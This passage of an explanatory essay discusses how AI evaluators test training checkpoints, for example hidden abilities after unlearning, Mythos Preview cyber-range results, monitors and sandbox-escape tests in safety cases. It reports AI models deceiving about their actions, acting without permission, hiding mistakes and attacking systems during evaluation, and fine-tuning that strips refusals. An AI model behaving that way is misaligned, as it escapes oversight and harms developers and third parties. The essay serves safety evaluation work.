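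Earlier checkpoints from the same run can also help distinguish damage from misalignment. If the model began hiding mistakes before its general scores fell, damage is a poor explanation. Recovery is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues used training on correct health advice to reverse misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A return to good behaviour after unrelated training is therefore compatible with either explanation.

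### How much a failed test lowers the probability

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model still stores an ability that unlearning was meant to remove. A relearning test then fails to find it. Assume for now that the test never finds the ability in a model that lacks it. If p is the probability before the test and m is the share of stored abilities that the test misses, the probability afterwards is

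P(stored | test failed) = p · m / (p · m + 1 − p)

If 300 of 1,000 such models store the ability, a test that misses 60% of stored abilities will find nothing in 180 of those 300, or in any of the 700 models without the ability. Of the 880 models where the test finds nothing, 180, or about 20%, store the ability. If the test misses only 10%, it finds nothing in 730 models, of which 30, or about 4%, store the ability.

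| Probability before the test | After a failed test that misses 60% | After a failed test that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 30% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 71% | 29% |

For knowledge from pre-training, 30% may be too low a starting estimate of the probability that the knowledge is still in the model, because Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered most such knowledge after every unlearning method they tried. A developer who starts at 80% would still be at 29% after a good test finds nothing.

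Researchers have to estimate a test's miss rate from trials on models known to hide an ability. Deeb and Roger built one such model, and their test found most of the hidden facts. But one success gives little information about the miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 10% of stored abilities, researchers would need to try it on 29 such models without a miss. Those models would also have to hide the ability in much the same way as the model under suspicion.

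A second test helps only if it misses abilities for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests that each miss 60% of stored abilities will both miss 36% of them, so if neither finds the ability, the probability that it is still stored falls from 30% to about 13%. But if a relearning test misses an ability because the training examples were badly chosen, repeating the test with the same examples will probably miss it again.

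The assumption that the test never finds an ability in a model that lacks it breaks down when retraining teaches the ability, as it can with arithmetic, or only improves the model's test-taking. Let f be the share of models without the ability that nevertheless do well after retraining. The formula becomes

P(stored | test failed) = p · m / (p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − f))

The table again starts from 30%, with a test that misses 10% of stored abilities.

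| Models without the ability that learn it during the test (f) | Probability of storage if the test fails | Probability of storage if the test succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 8% | 44% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the test succeeds equally often whether or not the ability is stored, so neither result changes the probability that it is. Jain and colleagues' story models came close to this by the end of retraining, when the control had caught up. Stopping retraining earlier lowers f but raises m, because some stored abilities won't have returned yet.

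When a model regains an ability after retraining, the test may not show whether retraining retrieved the ability or taught it again. This matters for the claim that fine-tuning removed the ability. It matters less for the claim that nobody could get the ability from the model with little effort. A successful test counts against that second claim either way, as long as an attacker could get similar training data.

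### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show that results can change between checkpoints with the same name. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, the model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10.

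The success rate doubled, but 20 attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the checkpoint made no difference. If the nine successes were scattered at random over the two groups of ten attempts, the April group would have three or fewer about 18.5% of the time, and so would the May group. Adding the two gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

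That doesn't show that the two checkpoints were equally good, either. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, researchers would need 40 to 50 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Most of the reported test conditions matched. AISI used the same simulated network and gave each checkpoint ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI does not state in either post whether the prompts and the software that ran the model also stayed the same, so a change in either could explain part of the difference. The average number of completed steps would allow a finer comparison than the count of full successes. The April checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI plots the newer checkpoint's average in the May post without giving the figure.

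The change was more striking on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The April checkpoint never completed it. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the April checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21, so even this difference is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint has a higher success rate. But the three successes do refute the claim that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" for the newer checkpoint.

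*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives better evidence of a real improvement. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was three months ahead of the earlier trend. The April version was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The index includes AISI's simulated networks, so it isn't fully independent of the results above, but much of the jump came from other tests.

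Epoch AI attributes the Cooling Tower successes to the version released in April. AISI's first results therefore seem to come from the early checkpoint, which would mean that its published pre-deployment test understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners received. The shared name also confused the public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which, according to Epoch AI, was true of the early version.

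### Which checkpoints developers and evaluators test

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle." According to the European Commission, the chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk.

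The code's testing requirements vary across checkpoints. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. Kennedys, another law firm, says a provider must also reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

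A framework posted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, follows the same pattern and adds safety margins. With a margin, a developer acts before a test score reaches the danger level, in case the test missed some abilities. The margin would also have to cover any improvement between the last full evaluation and the release. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that this improvement can be large.

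Company policies have similar schedules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold. A test of the final checkpoint could come in time for the safeguards required before deployment, but would be too late for those required during development.

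OpenAI applied the stricter rule in August 2026, when it required its tightest security for work involving Astra, which it had not yet released. It had determined that Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, is narrower. Its risk assessments cover models deployed outside the company, but only some internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

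OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further checks that the company had in place by November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. During training, OpenAI also evaluates whether monitors can reliably detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI counts how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each stage of training, and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. These counts could reveal a fault that disappears and then returns. But OpenAI acknowledges that comparisons are harder because the tasks change, and that monitors can miss misbehaviour. If flags become rarer, the model may have improved, or the tasks may have given it fewer opportunities to misbehave. Running selected checkpoints on one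 fixed set of tasks would help tell these explanations apart. OpenAI already does something similar when it compares different models on the same set of past conversations.

Outside evaluators have also begun to get access to training checkpoints. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, including checkpoints, source code and training data. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms, under which METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.

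One checkpoint isn't enough to answer some of Apollo's questions about a model. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded the model for undermining its developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Tests of a finished model can address whether the behaviour can be provoked, but assessing what training rewarded requires the history of the run, and assessing past behaviour inside the company requires its logs.

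In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have a narrow scope and can't read internal messages, and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. thezvi points out that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR can set its own priorities only within the selected run and the agreed access, so its findings may not apply to OpenAI's other runs.

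### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has adopted a definition from AISI that limits the case to "a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties it to deployment in a given context. A test result for one checkpoint can therefore be good evidence in a safety case for one use and almost worthless in a case for another.

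A developer has to make the safety case for a training run before the later checkpoints exist. The case therefore needs evidence that the run will remain safe even if the model becomes more capable or less well behaved during training.

OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company. They combine measures to train good behaviour, contain the model and monitor what it does. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

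The guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the newest training runs to attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train. If a checkpoint can't escape, that supports the claim that the sandbox can hold that checkpoint, but not that it will hold a more capable one from later in the run. Developers therefore have to repeat the test as the model improves, as the guidelines recommend. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, which helps when a new checkpoint behaves in a way that no earlier test predicted.

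*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines OpenAI's post and notes that the guidelines include the ability to roll a model back. Rolling back means returning to an earlier checkpoint, which helps only if the developer knows that checkpoint was safe. A developer that tests only the newest checkpoint would have to test the older ones after something has gone wrong.

thezvi also argues that a developer should count an attempted violation as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Without that rule, a misaligned checkpoint in a strong sandbox could have the same incident record as a well-behaved one. The record would be evidence about the sandbox, but the developer might mistake it for evidence about the model. He doubts that all of OpenAI's measures together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

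Developers can also gather evidence from smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it conducted smaller ones and evaluated the results. This is safer than starting with the large run, but the smaller runs produce models with different weights from the large run's model, and longer training may change a model's behaviour. A safety case that uses such evidence has to explain why the results should carry over to the larger run.

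Alignment test results may not carry over even from one version of a model to the next, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI shelved the model in September after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. The next version will need its own tests, because the earlier results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for it.

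### When one checkpoint is enough

Concentrating on one checkpoint is reasonable for many deployed models. If a company runs the model on its own servers and never changes the weights, users interact with only that checkpoint, and what happened during training affects them only through its weights. A model whose refusals collapsed and recovered halfway through training is no more dangerous to its users than a model with identical weights whose refusals never collapsed.

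Testing every checkpoint also takes a lot of computation. Ten attempts on each of AISI's two simulated networks, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt, can take 2 billion tokens per checkpoint. Testing 50 checkpoints would take up to 100 billion tokens, and ten attempts per network are too few to detect even a doubling of the success rate. Other safeguards need the same resources. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, and that its stricter security significantly delayed research.

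Spreading a fixed number of test attempts over many checkpoints makes each checkpoint's result less precise. Suppose a developer can run 100 attempts. If it runs ten on each of ten checkpoints, the standard error of each success rate can be as high as 16 percentage points. If it runs all 100 on the release checkpoint, the standard error is at most 5 points, so this plan is better for a claim about the released model alone.

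The argument for testing only the release checkpoint depends on users receiving the weights that were tested, and the early results for Mythos Preview suggest that this can't be taken for granted. To check, the developer can record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with that of the deployed weights. The tests also have to resemble the way people will use the model, because a new tool or a larger token budget can change what it does even if its weights stay the same.

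Testing only the release checkpoint doesn't protect against harm during development. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, and a test at the end of training would have come too late to prevent it. The checkpoints that matter for this risk are those that can use tools or reach other computers, even if the company never intends to release them.

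If the developer trains the model further, the old result may not hold for the new weights. A full evaluation after every small update would be wasteful, so the developer could run a short, fixed set of tests each time and repeat the full evaluation if any score changed by more than its known noise. The set should include tests that earlier versions passed easily, because further training can damage behaviour that nobody was trying to change.

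Customer fine-tuning is harder to cover, since the developer doesn't know in advance what data customers will use. Zheng and colleagues removed a model's refusals with ten examples, and even harmless data can weaken them. Before release, a developer could fine-tune copies of each release candidate on several ordinary datasets and one harmful one, then compare how well the candidates' safe behaviour lasts. A developer that hosts customers' fine-tuned models can also test each one before use and withhold any that fail.

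A developer can do neither once it has published the weights. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing the open-weight model v3.2 without reporting any safety tests. The newsletter noted that users can easily remove the guardrails from such models. Testing the published checkpoint would have been better than nothing, but its refusals would be little evidence of what a determined user could make it do.

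A safety claim about an open-weight model has to cover the checkpoints that other people could produce from it. No one can test them all, so the claim must state a limit on the attacker's data and computation, such as the 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The evaluators should report the most dangerous checkpoint they could produce within that limit. Even a good result would need review later, because the published weights stay the same while retraining methods improve and computation gets cheaper.
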